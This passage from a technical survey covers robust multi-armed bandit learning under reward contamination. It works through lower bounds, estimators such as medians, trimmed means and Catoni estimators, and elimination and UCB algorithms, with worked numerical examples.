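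1. Take an ordinary bandit with two arms. Half of each arm's rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, and the rest are zeros and ones. Among the zeros and ones, the share of ones is 55% for arm 1 and 45% for arm 2. The arms' medians are then 0.55 and 0.45, so the gap is 0.1.
2. Relabel some rewards as corrupt. For arm 1, the corrupt rewards are 5% of the total, all of them zeros, and the remaining rewards have a median of 0.60. For arm 2, they are 5% of the total, all of them ones, and the remaining rewards have a median of 0.40.
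3. The same data now describe a contaminated bandit with a clean gap of 0.2. Each arm has an unavoidable bias of 0.05, so the effective gap is 0.1, the same as the ordinary gap.
4. Run any algorithm for contaminated bandits on these data. If it reliably names arm 1, it has also solved the ordinary problem, so it needs at least as many pulls as an ordinary gap of 0.1 requires.

The clean gap is twice the ordinary one, but this does not help the learner. The rewards mix a uniform distribution with zeros and ones because the median of a pure 0/1 arm jumps between 0 and 1, and it is unclear how to shift the median of a Gaussian arm by exactly the unavoidable bias.

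A malicious adversary can choose which clean rewards to replace, which roughly doubles the effect. The ordinary data from step 1 are then consistent with clean medians of 0.65 and 0.35.

The table applies the formula to arms of this kind with a fixed clean gap of 0.1. The unavoidable bias of each arm is ε for an oblivious or prescient adversary and 2ε for a malicious one. Each multiple is the bound divided by its value at ε = 0.

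| ε | Effective gap, oblivious or prescient | Multiple of pulls | Effective gap, malicious | Multiple of pulls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 1.6 | 0.06 | 2.8 |
| 0.02 | 0.06 | 2.8 | 0.02 | 25 |
| 0.025 | 0.05 | 4 | 0 | Impossible |
| 0.04 | 0.02 | 25 | None | Impossible |
| 0.045 | 0.01 | 100 | None | Impossible |
| 0.05 | 0 | Impossible | None | Impossible |

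As ε grows, the number of pulls needed rises slowly at first, then very steeply. Increasing ε from 0.04 to 0.045 quadruples it. Contamination also has a much larger effect on arms close to the best one than on distant arms. At ε = 0.04, an oblivious adversary multiplies the pulls needed by 25 for an arm with a gap of 0.1, but by only 1.9 for an arm with a gap of 0.3.

The theorem shows that hard cases exist for every set of effective gaps, but other clean distributions with the same gaps may be easier. Its constant is unspecified, so it gives how fast the required number of pulls grows, but not the number itself.

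### Regret and the smallest divergence

A learner trying to maximize reward must keep checking whether an arm that looks worse is actually the best. Agrawal and colleagues prove a lower bound on how often it must check. The bound applies to every *uniformly good* algorithm, meaning one whose expected number of pulls of each worse arm grows more slowly than any power of T, even T^0.01, on every problem in a given class, whatever the arms and the contamination. This condition excludes an algorithm that always pulls arm 1, since it does well only when arm 1 is the best.

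Suppose arm 2 is worse than arm 1. In an alternative problem, arm 2's clean mean is slightly above arm 1's, and the clean rewards are otherwise unchanged. The algorithm should pull arm 2 rarely in the original problem and nearly always in the alternative, but only arm 2's rewards can distinguish the two problems. If the algorithm fails to detect the alternative, it pulls the wrong arm in nearly all T rounds, so the probability of this failure must be close to 1/T. The evidence rule then requires the number of pulls of arm 2 to be about log T divided by the KL divergence.

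The adversary can corrupt the rewards in both problems, and it chooses the corrupt rewards that make the divergence smallest. For large T and the worst contamination, the expected number of pulls of a worse arm is therefore at least

log T / KL_ε,

where KL_ε is the smallest KL divergence between two kinds of observed distribution. The worse arm can produce the first, and an arm at least as good as the best one can produce the second. Multiplying by the gap gives that arm's contribution to regret. At ε = 0, the formula reduces to the classical lower bound for clean bandits. The adversary gains nothing essential by changing its distributions over time, since the bound already holds when they stay fixed.

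Like a confidence interval that is sure to narrow, logarithmic regret requires a known cap on ε below one half.

### Where the adversary puts the corrupt rewards

Calculating KL_ε requires finding the adversary's best choice. Agrawal and colleagues show that this choice is a pair of distributions like the one Huber described in 1965 for testing between two hypotheses. Statisticians call it the *least favourable pair* because, of all the observed distributions the two arms can produce, these two are the hardest to tell apart.

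The adversary puts its corrupt rewards where they destroy the most evidence. Very high rewards are strong evidence for the better arm because they are much more common from it than from the worse arm. The adversary therefore gives the worse arm extra high rewards and the better arm extra low ones. In each tail, it spreads them so that the ratio between the two observed densities is constant. In between, it adds nothing, so the ratio is the same as for clean rewards. The result is a *clipped* likelihood ratio, which is the clean ratio kept between a lower and an upper limit.

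For Gaussian arms with a standard deviation of 1, the two limits are c and 1/c. The value of c has to make the corrupt rewards add up to a share of exactly ε, so it solves

1/(1 − ε) = cΦ(u) + Φ(v),

where u = Δ/2 − log(1/c)/Δ and v = Δ/2 + log(1/c)/Δ. As before, Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian draw is less than x. If the worse arm has a mean of 0, its corrupt rewards all lie above v, and the better arm's all lie below u.

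With a gap of 1 and ε = 0.1, the solution is c ≈ 0.536, which gives u ≈ −0.12 and v ≈ 1.12. Without contamination, 13% of the worse arm's rewards and 45% of the better arm's would be above 1.12. With contamination, clean rewards above 1.12 make up 11.8% of the worse arm's observations, and the adversary adds its full 10% in that range, for a total of 21.8%. The better arm's share falls to 40.6%. Any reward above 1.12 is then only 1.87 times as likely under the better arm as under the worse one, however high it is. Without contamination, the ratio for a reward of 4 would be 33.

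About nine in ten of the worse arm's corrupt rewards lie between 1.12 and 3, where they look like ordinary high rewards. Absurdly large values would help the adversary much less, because the learner could discard them. If the adversary set every corrupt reward of both arms to one million, the divergence would be 0.45, only slightly below its value of 0.5 without corruption.

The learner can also use the clipped ratio. Vallinayagam and colleagues explain that the best test between two known distributions under Huber contamination multiplies the clipped ratios of all the observations, so no single reward can decide the outcome. They note that the equations for the clipping limits have no simple solution, and that no one has a direct formula for the number of observations needed in terms of ε and the two clean distributions. They also show that if ε is below a small multiple of the squared Hellinger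 distance (another measure of how much two distributions differ), contamination increases this number by at most a constant factor. For Gaussian arms with a small gap, the squared Hellinger distance is proportional to Δ².

They also compare Huber contamination with a broader model in which the adversary can remove clean rewards as well as add corrupt ones. The number of observations a learner needs under the broader model at ε is at most a constant multiple of the number it needs under Huber contamination at 2ε. This is consistent with the malicious adversary roughly doubling the unavoidable bias.

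### Gaussian arms with a gap of 1

Agrawal and colleagues give the Gaussian divergence in terms of c:

KL_ε = (1 − ε)[(1 − c)Φ(u) log(1/c) + (Δ²/2)(Φ(v) − Φ(u)) − Δ(φ(u) − φ(v))],

where φ is the density of a standard Gaussian. For a gap of 1 and ε = 0.1, this is 0.9 × (0.1304 + 0.2092 − 0.1836), or about 0.140. Without contamination, the divergence is 0.5. The minimum number of pulls of the worse arm therefore rises from 2 log T to about 7.1 log T. Over 100,000 rounds, these formulas give 23 and 82 pulls.

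The same calculation for other contamination rates, still with a gap of 1, gives:

| ε | Smallest distinguishable gap | KL_ε | Minimum pulls of the worse arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 2 log T |
| 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.415 | 2.4 log T |
| 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.256 | 3.9 log T |
| 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.140 | 7.1 log T |
| 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.024 | 42 log T |
| 0.25 | 0.86 | 0.0028 | About 360 log T |
| 0.277 | 1.00 | 0 | Logarithmic regret impossible |

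At ε = 0.01, contamination adds few pulls of the worse arm, but at ε = 0.25 the formula gives about 3,300 such pulls in 10,000 rounds. The theorem describes the limit as T grows, so it provides little information about short runs. For example, at T = 1,000 and ε = 0.25, the formula gives more pulls of the worse arm than there are rounds.

### Very small and very large gaps

For clean Gaussian arms, the divergence is positive at any gap above zero, but under contamination it stays at zero until the gap reaches the smallest distinguishable size.

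Beyond the flat region, the divergence rises slowly. At ε = 0.1, it is roughly 0.25 times the square of the effective gap when that gap is small. The minimum number of pulls is then proportional to one over the squared effective gap, as in the bound for best-arm identification, although the two proofs use different arms and goals. With a gap of 0.5, the minimum is about 76 log T pulls, compared with 8 log T for clean rewards.

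At the other extreme, widening the gap eventually stops helping. If two clean Gaussian arms are very far apart, a single reward is enough to tell them apart. But at ε = 0.1, the adversary can make a tenth of each arm's rewards look as if they came from the other arm. Every reward then falls into one of two well-separated groups, and the learner has to work out which group is the 90% and which is the 10%. Moving the groups further apart does not make this any easier. The divergence approaches

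(1 − 2ε) log((1 − ε)/ε),

which is 1.76 at ε = 0.1. The minimum number of pulls therefore never falls below about 0.57 log T.

With contaminated rewards, the lower bound on regret can increase with the gap. When the gap grows from 4 to 8, the bound rises from 2.6 log T to 4.6 log T, because the number of pulls of the suboptimal arm hardly changes and each one adds twice as much regret. With clean rewards, the same change would halve the bound, from 0.5 log T to 0.25 log T.

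Heavy tails also reduce the benefit of a large gap, even when all the rewards are clean. Basu and colleagues prove this for Student's t distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails than the Gaussian. When the gap Δ is larger than the standard deviation σ, their lower bound on pulls is log T / (4 log(Δ/σ) + 22). This bound shrinks only with the logarithm of the gap, but it still approaches zero as the gap grows, unlike the limit under contamination.

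### Three regimes for rewards of 0 and 1

Basu and colleagues also study arms with two possible rewards. In their example, one arm succeeds as often as the other fails, so the success rates are (1 + Δ)/2 and (1 − Δ)/2, and both arms have the same standard deviation σ. The difficulty depends on the gap relative to σ:

| Gap | Range for these arms at ε = 0.1 | Effect of the worst contamination |
|---|---|---|
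| At most 2σε/√(1 − 2ε) | Up to 0.111 | The arms can look identical |
| Between that threshold and 2σ | 0.111 to 0.707 | The minimum number of pulls depends on both the gap and ε |
| Above 2σ | Above 0.707 | At least log T / [(1 − 2ε) log((1 − ε)/ε)] pulls, whatever the gap |

The lower threshold looks different from the one for rewards between 0 and 1, which is ε/(1 − ε), but for these arms they are the same. The variance of a 0/1 reward is its success rate times its failure rate, so σ² = (1 − Δ²)/4 and 2σ = √(1 − Δ²). Substituting this into the threshold and squaring both sides gives

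Δ²(1 − 2ε) = ε²(1 − Δ²).

Moving the Δ² terms to the left gives Δ²(1 − ε)² = ε², so Δ = ε/(1 − ε).

One example in the middle regime has clean success rates of 0.6 and 0.4, with ε = 0.1. The adversary sets the better arm's corrupt rewards to 0 and the worse arm's to 1, so the observed rates are 0.54 and 0.46. The gap shrinks from 0.2 to 0.08, and the KL divergence falls from 0.081 to 0.013. The minimum number of pulls of the worse arm rises from about 12 log T to about 78 log T.

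These numbers come directly from the observed success rates. Basu and colleagues instead use a "corrupted gap" of (1 − ε)Δ − 2εσ. The gap between the observed rates is (1 − ε)Δ − ε, which is slightly smaller and reaches zero at their threshold. Their formula for the divergence in the middle regime is also too low when the gap is small, by a factor of up to about two even without contamination. The three regimes and the threshold remain useful, but the constant in that formula is unreliable.

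In the top regime, the divergence has the same cap as for Gaussian arms with means far apart. The adversary can reach this cap when one arm always succeeds and the other always fails, because at ε = 0.1 the observed success rates are then 0.9 and 0.1.

### Linear regret below the threshold

If the gap is at or below the threshold, the learner can keep losing reward at a constant rate however long it runs. Take ε = 0.1 and two possible problems with a gap of 0.1:

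| | Clean success rate, arm 1 | Clean success rate, arm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Problem A | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Problem B | 0.45 | 0.55 |

In both problems, the adversary sets 5% of the better arm's corrupt rewards to 1, and 95% of the worse arm's. The observed success rate is then 0.9 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5 for the better arm and 0.9 × 0.45 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.5 for the worse one, so both arms look like fair coins in both problems.

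Because the data have the same distribution in A and B, any algorithm pulls arm 1 in the same expected fraction of rounds, f, in both. Over T rounds, its clean regret is (1 − f)ΔT in problem A and fΔT in problem B. These add up to ΔT, so at least one is ΔT/2 or more. In 10,000 rounds with a gap of 0.1, the learner loses at least 500 successes in one of the two problems. Choosing an arm at random in every round loses exactly 500 in both, which is the best possible worst case for this pair.

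The same argument applies to Gaussian arms when the adversary can make their observed distributions identical. It also applies to best-arm identification, where any algorithm picks the wrong arm at least half the time in one of the two problems.

The loss grows with the number of arms. Suppose one of ten arms has a clean success rate of 0.55 and the others 0.45, but contamination makes all ten look like fair coins. On average, the learner pulls some arm in at most a tenth of the rounds. If that arm is the best one, the learner loses an average of at least 90% of the 0.1 gap per round.

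With two arms, the worst gap is equal to the threshold. For rewards between 0 and 1, the learner at this gap loses at least ε/(2(1 − ε)) per round in one of the two problems, which is about 0.005 at ε = 0.01 and 0.056 at ε = 0.1. For example, a learner that always pulls arm 1 has no regret in problem A but loses the full gap in every round of problem B.

### From more pulls to no information

As the contamination rate ε grows, the learner first needs more pulls, then faces a permanent error, and finally gets no information about which arm is better. The permanent error begins at a lower ε when the gap between the arms' means is smaller. For Gaussian arms with a standard deviation of 1, contamination can hide a gap of 0.1 once ε reaches about 3.8%, but can hide a gap of 1 only once ε reaches 27.7%.

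Even when contamination hides the gap between two arms, a learner can still rule out much worse arms. With unlimited Gaussian data, if the learner picks the arm with the highest observed median, that arm's clean mean is below the best arm's by at most the smallest distinguishable gap. At ε = 0.5, the learner can't rule out any arm, since even an arm that always succeeds and one that always fails can both look like fair coins.

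## Guarantees for finding the best arm

Several algorithms for best-arm identification come close to the lower bounds. Their guarantees have two parameters, a tolerance α and an error probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm returns an arm whose clean median (or mean) is below the best arm's by at most α plus the unavoidable biases of those two arms. Such an algorithm is called (α, δ)-PAC ("probably approximately correct"). Smaller values of α and δ require more pulls.

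Altschuler and colleagues write their definition with a single term U, which has to cover both biases. If every worse arm has a positive effective gap, the learner can find the best arm itself.

These guarantees are for a learner that decides when to stop. *Probabilistic Sequential Shrinking* instead fixes the number of pulls in advance and measures corruption by its amount per step. If that amount is below a certain threshold, the probability that its algorithm finds the best arm approaches 1 as the number of pulls grows.

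### Estimating an arm by its median

Altschuler and colleagues estimate each arm by the median of its observed rewards, and they prove that this works with a counting argument. At ε = 0.1, contamination alone can push the observed median up to the 55.6th percentile of the clean rewards. Allowing five more points for chance gives the 60.6th percentile. If a reward counts as "high" when it is corrupt or lies above that percentile, the probability of a high reward is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.394, or about 0.455. The observed median can exceed the 60.6th percentile only if at least half the rewards are high. By Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that an average strays far from its expected value, the probability of this is at most 1.7% after 1,000 pulls and 0.03% after 2,000.

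The argument treats every corrupt reward as high, whatever its value, so a prescient adversary, which knows the clean rewards, gains nothing over an oblivious one. A malicious adversary has an advantage because it can choose which rewards to replace. To raise the median, it replaces only rewards below the clean median, moving each observation from the lower half to the upper half. At ε = 0.1, it can push the observed median to the 60th percentile of the clean rewards.

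In general, an oblivious or prescient adversary can move the median by ε/(2(1 − ε)) on the percentile scale, where 0.5 is the median, and a malicious one can move it by ε. After n pulls, sampling error adds at most about √(2 log(2/δ)/n), or √(2 log(3/δ)/n) if the adversary is malicious. *Robust Pareto Set Identification with Contaminated Bandit Feedback* (2022) applies the same two limits to arms with several kinds of reward, where the learner looks for every arm that no other arm outperforms on every kind of reward.

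### How steep the distribution must be

If few clean rewards lie close to the median, a shift of a few percentiles can move it a long way. Altschuler and colleagues therefore assume that the cumulative distribution rises steeply enough near the median. They measure distance in units of the *median absolute deviation* (MAD), which is the median distance of the clean rewards from their own median. Over each MAD, the cumulative probability must rise by at least 1/B, for some constant B. The bias is then at most

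B × MAD × ε/(2(1 − ε))

for an oblivious or prescient adversary, and B × MAD × ε for a malicious one. B is 4 for uniform rewards and about 4.3 for Gaussian rewards over the middle 40% of the distribution. The condition has to hold at least as far from the median as contamination can push it.

The condition concerns only the centre of the reward distribution, so a heavy-tailed distribution can satisfy it, as the Cauchy does. Rewards that are always 0 or 1 fail it, because their cumulative distribution function is flat between the two values.

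The learner needs an upper bound on ε to set the minimum number of pulls. It also needs B and an upper bound on the MAD, which Altschuler and colleagues say would be hard or impossible to estimate in practice. A learner can calculate B if it knows the shape of the clean distribution, even without knowing its location or scale.

### From estimates to an answer

The simplest algorithm pulls every arm equally often and selects the one with the highest observed median. Suppose there are ten arms whose clean rewards are uniform over a range of width 1, and ε = 0.1. With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the learner needs about 4,800 pulls of each arm. The selected arm's clean median is then at most 0.21 below the highest clean median, and the biases account for 0.11 of that.

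This wastes pulls on arms that are clearly bad. *Successive elimination*, which Even-Dar, Mannor and Mansour designed for clean bandits, stops pulling them. The contaminated version works as follows:

1. Pull every arm enough times for the limits on the median to apply.
2. In each round, pull every remaining arm at least once more and update its median.
3. Calculate a margin for chance, which after r rounds is B × MAD × √(2 log(3/δᵣ)/r). Here δᵣ is the share of the error probability δ set aside for one arm in that round.
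4. Drop every arm whose median is more than two margins below the highest median.
5. Stop when one arm remains.

The margin accounts for sampling error but not contamination, which is enough when all effective gaps are positive. With probability at least 1 − δ, every observed median stays within its bias plus one margin of the clean median. Even if contamination lowers the best arm's median and raises another arm's as far as possible, the best arm would still have the higher median without sampling error. Sampling error can put the best arm behind, but by less than two margins, so the learner never drops it. The learner drops a worse arm, at the latest, when four margins total less than that arm's effective gap.

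The total number of pulls is at most of order

sum over the worse arms of (1/Δ̃² + N) × log(k/(δΔ̃)),

where k is the number of arms, Δ̃ is an arm's effective gap and N accounts for the initial pulls. Apart from logarithmic factors and N, this matches the lower bound.

The table gives the maximum number of rounds the learner needs to drop the worse of two arms under the elimination rule. Each arm has uniform rewards over a range of width 1, the clean gap is 0.2 and δ = 0.05.

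| ε | Oblivious or prescient adversary | Malicious adversary |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20,100 | 20,100 |
| 0.05 | 38,900 | 89,900 |
| 0.10 | 116,000 | No guarantee |
| 0.15 | 2.0 million | No guarantee |

These are worst-case limits, and the learner will often stop sooner. But it cannot check from the rewards alone that the effective gaps are positive. If they are not, it may still stop and name a single arm, even though the data could not have shown which arm is best.

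Altschuler and colleagues also bound how low a single reward from the chosen arm is likely to be, using the observed MAD and no extra pulls. For clean rewards uniform between 0 and 1, 80% of rewards exceed 0.2. With unlimited data and an observed median and MAD equal to the clean values, their formula gives a threshold of about 0.16 at ε = 0.01. At ε = 0.1 it gives −0.19, which is useless for rewards that cannot be negative.

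### Effective gaps do not add up

Faster elimination methods exist for clean rewards. *Median elimination* drops the arms whose estimates fall below the median estimate in each round. It may drop the best arm as long as a nearly equal one remains, and the loss allowed shrinks each round so that the total stays below α. *Exponential-gap elimination* uses median elimination to choose a reference arm, then drops arms whose estimates are too far below that arm's.

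Altschuler and colleagues explain why their approach does not extend to these methods. With clean rewards, if arm B is 0.02 worse than arm A, and arm C is 0.01 worse than B, then C is 0.03 worse than A. Effective gaps do not add up in this way. Suppose each arm has an unavoidable bias of 0.05, and the tolerance α is also 0.05:

| Arm | Clean median | Effective gap to A | Acceptable answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
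| A | 1.00 | – | Yes |
| B | 0.88 | 0.02 | Yes |
| C | 0.79 | 0.11 | No |

In an early round with few pulls, median elimination may drop A because B looks about as good. Later, contamination can lower B's observed median to 0.83 and raise C's to 0.84, so the learner drops B and names C as the best arm. The effective gap between B and C is −0.01. Adding this to the effective gap of 0.02 between A and B gives 0.01, far below the true value of 0.11 for A and C, because the sum subtracts B's bias twice. Each time a new arm replaces the previous favourite, the learner's loss can grow by another two biases.

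Successive elimination avoids this by keeping A, so that C has to compete with A directly.

The example depends on contamination that changes between rounds, which the model allows. If each arm's observed distribution stayed fixed, B could not look good in one round and bad in the next. The learner could then rank the observed medians with any standard method, and the losses from contamination would not accumulate.

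### Median or mean?

Most bandit research defines the best arm as the one with the highest mean. Altschuler and colleagues chose the median because they wanted to allow clean distributions that have no mean, and because arbitrary contamination makes the mean impossible to estimate without further assumptions. Mukherjee, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Mean-based Best Arm Identification in Stochastic Bandits under Reward Contamination*, object that this changes the problem, since the mean and median can differ considerably. They keep the mean as the target and add an assumption about the tails.

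The choice makes no difference for symmetric rewards, but it can for skewed ones. Consider two arms with log-normal rewards, which means that the logarithm of the reward is Gaussian:

| Arm | Mean of the logarithm | Standard deviation of the logarithm | Median reward | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.2 | 2.72 | 5.58 |
| 2 | 1.05 | 1.0 | 2.86 | 4.71 |

Arm 2 has the higher median, but arm 1 has the higher mean because it occasionally gives very large rewards. A company that wants the most total revenue should choose arm 1. A patient choosing a treatment might care more about the typical outcome and prefer arm 2. Mukherjee and colleagues simulate nearly the same arms, but with the two standard deviations swapped. Arm 2 then has both the higher median and the higher mean, so the simulation does not test the case where different arms have the highest median and the highest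 mean.

It can take much less contamination to hide the difference in means than the difference in medians. At ε = 0.01, an oblivious adversary can move the two medians towards each other by a total of about 0.08, less than their gap of 0.14, so the learner can still be sure which arm has the better median. The means are 0.87 apart, but the rewards have standard deviations of about 10 and 6. If the learner knows only those standard deviations, the unavoidable biases in its estimates of the means add up to about 1.6, so it can't be sure which arm has the better mean.

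### Trimmed means for thin tails

Mukherjee and colleagues assume that rewards are *sub-Gaussian*, meaning that their tails are at least as thin as those of a Gaussian with a known scale σ. This covers all bounded rewards, including 0/1 rewards, but not log-normal ones. They also assume that the effective gaps are positive, that ε has a known upper bound below one half, and that the adversary is oblivious. They leave the case of stronger adversaries open.

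The learner estimates each arm's mean with a *trimmed mean*, the average after removing the most extreme observations at both ends. For sub-Gaussian rewards, the unavoidable bias is of order σε√log(1/ε), slightly larger than for Gaussian rewards, where it is of order σε. The extra factor arises because the top fraction ε of sub-Gaussian rewards can lie about σ√(2 log(1/ε)) from the mean, and corrupt rewards can look the same.

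The algorithms trim a fraction ε/2 of the rewards from each end, which is too little if all the corruption is on one side. Suppose the clean mean is 0, ε is 0.1 and every corrupt reward is one million. Trimming the top 5% removes only half of the corrupt rewards, and the trimmed mean is still about 56,000. The paper's error bound therefore fails for this contamination, although an oblivious adversary can produce it.

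Trimming more solves the problem. *Information theoretic limits of robust sub-Gaussian mean estimation under star-shaped constraints* (2024) describes a trimmed mean by Lugosi and Mendelson with cut-offs at a fraction 8ε + 12 log(4/δ)/N from each end, where N is half the sample size. This version also requires knowing ε, which must be below 1/32. The elimination proof of Altschuler and colleagues works with any estimate whose error is at most a fixed bias plus a term that shrinks quickly enough, so a sufficiently trimmed mean can replace the median. The constants would differ from those of Mukherjee and colleagues.

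**Two algorithms.** The first algorithm of Mukherjee and colleagues is successive elimination with trimmed means instead of medians. Their second, a *gap-based* algorithm, concentrates on the two arms that are hardest to separate:

1. If any arm has had fewer than √t pulls by round t, or fewer than a fixed minimum, pull the least-pulled arm.
2. Otherwise, find the arm with the highest trimmed mean, and the rival whose confidence interval overlaps most with that arm's.
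3. Pull whichever of the two has the wider interval.
4. Stop when the intervals no longer overlap and every arm has had the minimum number of pulls.

The algorithm uses the √t rule because effective gaps are not additive. In the clean version of the algorithm, one initial pull of each arm is enough for the proof. Under contamination, the proof also needs the leading arm to be the true best arm from some point on, which the rule ensures by pulling every arm regularly.

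As δ approaches zero, the average number of pulls divided by log(1/δ) is at most

max(8k/ε², 64βH).

Here β is any constant above 1, and H is the sum of 2σ²/Δ̃² over the arms, where the best arm is given the runner-up's effective gap. Mukherjee and colleagues prove a lower bound of H, so the algorithm is optimal up to a constant factor when the second term is larger. For successive elimination, the second term has extra logarithmic factors, as it does with medians.

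Oddly, the first term grows as contamination falls. With δ = 0.05, the minimum is about 2,400 pulls per arm at ε = 0.1 and 240,000 at ε = 0.01. The proof needs this many pulls to ensure that the trimmed fraction, which shrinks with ε, covers the extreme clean rewards. Contamination itself does not require this many pulls. Lugosi and Mendelson's rule trims a larger fraction when the sample is small, and it can work with about 250 observations at ε = 0.01.

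### Heavy tails

*Minimax M-estimation under Adversarial Contamination* (Bhatt, Fang and colleagues, 2022) replaces the sub-Gaussian assumption with a much weaker one. The learner needs only an upper bound on the average of |Y − μ|^(1+s), for some s between 0 and 1, where Y is a clean reward and μ is its mean. With s = 1 this bounds the variance, while smaller values of s allow the variance to be infinite.

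Their adversary may inspect all n observations and then change up to a fraction ε of them, so it is stronger than an oblivious one.

Bhatt and colleagues adapt an estimator by Olivier Catoni. The ordinary mean is the point θ at which the total distance to the observations above it equals the total distance to those below. Catoni's estimator instead balances a function ψ of these distances, which is close to the distance itself near zero but grows only logarithmically for distant observations. Bhatt and colleagues also cap ψ at A, which is log 2 when s = 1. Changing one observation then changes the sum of the ψ values by at most 2A, however extreme the corrupt reward, so changing εn observations changes it by at most 2Aεn.

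The guarantee holds for ε up to about 36% when the variance is finite, but only up to 26% at s = 0.5 and 16% at s = 0.1. The corresponding limit for Lugosi and Mendelson's trimmed mean is about 6%, though Bhatt and colleagues point out that its designers did not try to maximize this limit.

The bias is of order σ√ε when the variance is finite, and of order ε^(s/(1+s)) in general. Both rates are optimal up to a constant factor. At s = 0.5, reducing contamination from 10% to 0.1% cuts the bias by a factor of only about 4.6.

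This generality makes the guarantee weaker when the rewards are well behaved. The table shows how large the gap between two arms with standard deviation σ must be for their effective gap to be positive. The last column uses the most favourable tuning of Bhatt and colleagues' bound.

| ε | Gaussian arms, medians, oblivious or prescient adversary | Gaussian arms, medians, malicious adversary | Any arms with finite variance, capped Catoni estimator |
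|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.025σ | 0.05σ | 0.34σ |
| 0.05 | 0.13σ | 0.25σ | 0.86σ |
| 0.10 | 0.28σ | 0.51σ | 1.40σ |
| 0.20 | 0.64σ | 1.05σ | 2.69σ |
| 0.30 | 1.13σ | 1.68σ | 4.88σ |

When ε = 0.1 and the learner knows only the standard deviation σ, Huber contamination can prevent it from identifying the best arm if the gap between arms is up to 0.71σ, but not if the gap is larger. The guarantee for Catoni's estimator requires a gap about twice that size, partly because it holds against a stronger adversary.

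For best-arm identification, Bhatt and colleagues use the estimator in an elimination algorithm that works in phases. Each phase slightly increases the number of pulls per arm, for example by 1%, and the learner updates its estimates and drops arms only at the end of a phase. The learner therefore solves the balancing equation far less often than if it updated after every pull. It also runs fewer tests, so it can give each one a larger share of the error probability δ and use narrower margins.

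With finite variance, an arm's contribution to the number of pulls falls from order log(k/(δΔ̃))/Δ̃² to order log(k log(1/Δ̃)/δ)/Δ̃². For ten arms, δ = 0.05 and an effective gap of 0.01, the logarithm falls from 9.9 to 6.8, which reduces the pulls by about a third if the constants are equal. With infinite variance, the power of Δ̃ in the denominator rises from 2 to (1 + s)/s. At s = 0.5 the power is 3, so halving the effective gap multiplies the pulls by about eight.

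Bhatt and colleagues also consider a learner whose upper bound on ε is much too high. The learner calculates an estimate and an interval using that bound, then repeats this with a quarter of the bound, a sixteenth and so on. It uses the last estimate before the intervals stop sharing a common point. When the variance is finite, the contamination error of this estimate is of order σ√ε for the true ε. But the learner cannot calculate this smaller error, so it still needs its original upper bound to show that the effective gaps are positive.

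## Guarantees for earning reward while learning

A learner that tries to maximize its total reward loses some whenever it pulls a worse arm, even to test it. Most algorithms for this goal build on the *upper-confidence-bound* (UCB) rule for clean bandits. In each round, the learner gives every arm an index, which is its average reward plus a margin for uncertainty, and pulls the arm with the highest index. The index is roughly the highest mean the arm could plausibly have. An arm can have a high index because its average reward is high or because the learner has pulled it only a few times, in which case another pull narrows the margin.

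For clean rewards between 0 and 1, the margin after n pulls is √(2 log T / n). As long as every true mean lies within the margin of its estimate, the best arm's index is at least its true mean. A worse arm's index is at most its true mean plus two margins, so the learner pulls that arm only while two margins exceed the gap Δ. The learner therefore pulls it at most about 8 log T / Δ² times, and each pull adds Δ to regret, for a total of at most about 8 log T / Δ.

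### How one corrupt reward can bury the best arm

Suppose the best arm has a clean mean of 1.0, its rival has a mean of 0.9, and both have a standard deviation of 0.5. A suitable margin in round t is 0.5√(4 log t / n). After ten pulls of the best arm, the learner has nine rewards close to 1 and one corrupt reward of −20, so the average is −1.1. In round 10,000 the margin is 0.96 and the index is −0.14, far below the rival's. The learner therefore stops pulling the best arm, and without new pulls the average stays at −1.1. The margin grows with log t, but the index would reach 0.9 only after about 10¹⁷ rounds. At ε = 0.01, about one run in ten has at least one corrupt reward among an arm's first ten rewards.

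A single corrupt reward that makes a worse arm look good does less harm, because the learner then pulls that arm more often and the new rewards bring its average back down. Steady contamination prevents this correction. In the example with three arms in the wrong order, the learner ends up pulling the second-best arm in nearly every round.

### Medians and trimmed averages

The obvious repair is to keep the UCB rule and replace the average with a robust estimate. Kapoor, Patel and Kar (2019) used the median in *Corruption-Tolerant Bandit Learning* and proved a guarantee on clean regret for Gaussian rewards. The guarantee requires the corrupt rewards to be bounded, but the learner need not know the bound. Basu and colleagues summarise the permitted contamination as ε below Δ/σ. The exact limit must be stricter, because when the gap Δ is 0.1σ, contamination of about 4% can already make two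 Gaussian arms look the same.

Niss and Tewari removed the limit on the size of corrupt rewards. Their adversary knows all past and future clean rewards and sees which arm the learner has pulled before deciding what to show. Its only constraint is the one on proportions, which keeps the corrupt share of each arm's rewards at or below ε at every moment. Their algorithm, crUCB, needs upper limits on ε and on the scale σ of the sub-Gaussian clean rewards. It comes in two versions:

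- The *trimmed mean* removes a fraction α from each end of the sorted rewards and averages the rest, where α is the learner's cap on ε.
- The *shorth mean* finds the shortest interval that contains a fraction 1 − α of the rewards and averages the rewards inside it.

The shorth mean can work better than the trimmed mean when the corrupt rewards all lie on one side. For example, suppose α is 0.2 and the ten rewards are 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1, 3 and 3, where the two 3s are corrupt. The trimmed mean discards both 3s but also the two lowest clean rewards, which gives 1.017. The shorth mean discards only the 3s and gives 0.975, the average of the clean rewards. However, the proven guarantee is weaker for the shorth mean.

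With the trimmed mean, the expected number of pulls of a worse arm is at most 64σ² log T / Δ² + 15, provided that

ε ≤ α ≤ Δ / (4(Δ + 4σ√(6 log T))),

where Δ is the smallest gap. For a gap of σ and 10,000 rounds, this allows contamination of 0.8% with the trimmed mean and 0.4% with the shorth mean. Niss and Tewari themselves call the constraint "quite strong". Part of the reason is that their proof treats each harmful reward as if it were as extreme as the largest clean reward so far. The bias in the proof therefore grows with √(log T), although the true unavoidable bias does not grow at all.

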